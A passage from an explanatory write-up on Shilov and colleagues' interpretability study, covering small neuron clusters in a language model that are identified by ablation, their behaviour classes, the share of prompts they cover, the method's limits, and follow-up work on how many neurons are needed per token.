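| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9, from 0 to 29 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (1.00) | is (0.65) |
| Detect a plural "-s" | 9 | 7, from 0 to 6 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (0.13) | leaders (0.53) |
| Detect an adverb's "-ly" | 8 | 2, from 0 to 1 | "two independent normally" | distributed (1.00) | variables (0.99) |
| Choose "st", "nd", "rd" or "th" | 21 | 9, from 1 to 27 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd (1.00) | th (0.99) |
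| Multiply | 42 | 4, from 18 to 21 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Promote "each other" | 6 | 5, from 12 to 29 | "farmers often come together to help" | each (0.81) | their (0.67) |
| Hold back "fraction" | 2 | 1, layer 29 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (0.21) | fractions (0.74) |

Without the "-ly" cluster, the model continues as if the text read "two independent normal", and without the plural cluster, it continues as if the text read "some NGO". Zero ablation can damage a model in ways unrelated to a neuron's role, but general damage would be unlikely to produce errors this specific.

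The multiplication cluster works on several forms of the task, including "2\*8=", prime factorisation and unit conversion. In the unit conversion example, the model follows "112km (" with "68mi", although the correct figure is just under 70 miles. The cluster therefore supports the model's own calculation, including its inaccuracy.

The researchers plotted a sample of 1,000 clusters that had each passed the test on at least ten prompts. The most common kind had fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, and often promoted a particular word or completed a common expression. Some clusters extended over about 15 layers.

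Shilov and colleagues used a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, to sort clusters by behaviour and see how common each kind was. It sorted the 5,281 clusters found at one resolution that had passed on at least ten prompts. For each cluster, they gave the model up to 100 passing prompts, with the predictions before and after removing the cluster.

| Behaviour | Share of clusters | Share of covered prompts |
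|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

About 150 grammar clusters cover five times as many prompts as the roughly 475 topic clusters, as one would expect if almost every text depends on grammar but only a few involve a particular topic such as football. The clusters at this resolution cover 5.7% of new prompts, and the retrieval and computation class, which includes arithmetic, factual recall and copying, covers at most about one prompt in 600.

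The classes also differ in depth. Neurons for completing parts of words are most common in layer 0, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Retrieval and computation neurons peak around layers 17 to 22. Grammar neurons are more concentrated from layer 18 onwards, although the six "an" neurons come earlier. Token suppression neurons are concentrated near the end of the model.

Shilov and colleagues treat this classification only as an illustration, since the labels may be wrong or too broad. Their own review of 1,378 clusters led them to tell the classifier that two of its more detailed labels should be rare, so the counts for those labels are not independent of that review.

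When the researchers remove one of the suppression clusters, a single word such as "salt" or "budget" tends to dominate the predictions in unrelated contexts. The neurons may detect when the word is wrong, or they may lower its probability by much the same amount on every prompt while other parts of the model raise it. The clusters should also be tested with mean ablation, which would help distinguish these cases because it would preserve a constant contribution.

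### One prompt in ten

At least one cluster passed on 10.3% of the new prompts. A few clusters account for a disproportionate share of those prompts. At one resolution, the ten most useful clusters cover about 1.5% of all prompts.

The coverage does not depend on the largest clusters, or on explaining only one layer:

| Largest cluster allowed | Layers explained | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
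| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

To count as explaining four layers, a single cluster must pass all three tests on the same set of at least four layers. The one-layer figure includes cases in which a cluster has only one neuron in the layer concerned. Such a case shows that one neuron, with any always-on neurons, explains that layer's contribution, but it gives no evidence that the neuron works with the rest of its cluster. A set of four layers contains at least four of the cluster's neurons, so 8.7% is a better measure of how often groups explain a prediction. Even then, one neuron may account for most of the effect, as in the copying cluster.

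The tests also give each prompt many chances to count, because one cluster passing on one set of layers is enough. Each of the 150 important neurons belongs to at most one cluster at each of six resolutions, so the researchers could test up to 900 clusters on one prompt, most of them on several sets of layers. Some clusters will pass by luck, and others because they happen to include one powerful neuron.

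In Shilov and colleagues' comparison of attribution scores on one million prompts, the real clusters explained at least one layer for 9.94% of prompts, while shuffled clusters did so for 2.91%. The shuffling exchanged neurons only within a layer, so every cluster kept its size and its layers, and every neuron appeared as often as before. The difference must therefore come from how the neurons were grouped, which is strong evidence that the groups are real. Shuffled results for four or twelve layers, which the researchers do not report, would show more directly whether the larger explanations also depend on the grouping.

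The ten-million-prompt search covered 10.3%, only slightly more than the 9.94% covered by the one-million-prompt search. The two used different test sets, so the comparison is rough. Extra resolutions did not help much either, as 14 of them covered 10.37%. More text of the same kind and finer tuning of the Leiden algorithm would probably not raise coverage much.

The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over too many neurons, or the method may miss their clusters. Shilov and colleagues accept both possibilities and list three ways to miss a cluster: the data may contain too few relevant prompts, attribution may not identify its neurons, or the partition may separate them. They therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups could explain. The figure is also specific to this mixture of text, a quarter of which is mathematical.

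### Parts of a prediction

The researchers use "explained" to mean partly explained. Even when a cluster passes the test on twelve layers, the other 20 MLPs and all the attention layers still run normally, and the coverage figure comes from counting clusters one at a time, without testing them together.

Because the search works only at the last token, it also misses any neurons that act at earlier positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions before others combine them at the equals sign, and the search can find only the second group. The plural cluster has a similar limit. It passes when the plural noun is the last word, but when the verb comes several words later, the model has already processed the noun at a position the tests don't cover. Shilov and colleagues defend using only the last token as a reasonable first step that avoided the complications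 of several positions, and they consider extending the method an important next step.

A more serious limitation for studying shared neurons is that each partition puts every neuron in only one cluster. If a neuron belongs to two computations of similar size, one of the clusters will lack it. That cluster may then fail the tests, leaving its prompts uncovered. If it is as redundant as the "an" cluster, it may pass anyway, but the results won't show that a neuron is missing. The researchers propose overlapping clusters as a natural extension.

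Pooling the six partitions produces some overlap, but the paper does not report how many neurons appear in clusters with different functions. The 17 always-on neurons are the clearest candidates for sharing, because each is important on more than a fifth of all prompts. But the method removes them from every cluster, and the paper does not describe what they compute.

Shilov and colleagues speculate that some computations end up in small groups of neurons because this reduces interference from other functions. Giving a function its own neurons uses up capacity, but this may be worthwhile for frequent functions that need precise answers, such as closing a parenthesis. Their experiments do not test this explanation. As they point out, frequent behaviours are also easier for the search to find, so their prominence among the clusters is weak evidence for the explanation.

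### How many neurons a whole prediction needs

Responses published in November 2026 addressed the broader claim that neurons are good units for understanding a model, rather than these clusters, but they bear on how far a cluster is from a complete explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs to keep on each token to make nearly the same predictions.

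The starting point was an experiment by Tigges and colleagues on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of the many small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. They kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. They did not change the one expert that processes every token. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

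inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons grew, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

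If Llama-3.1-8B needed about a fifth of its neurons, it would use around 90,000 per token, while each cluster contains at most 128. The two figures measure different things, since a cluster has to explain only some layers on some prompts. The 90,000 may also be too high, because inneratom-ai followed Tigges and colleagues in keeping the neurons with the strongest activations. In the search for clusters, activation strength was a poor guide to which neurons mattered, so ranking neurons by their effect on the output might preserve the predictions with fewer neurons.
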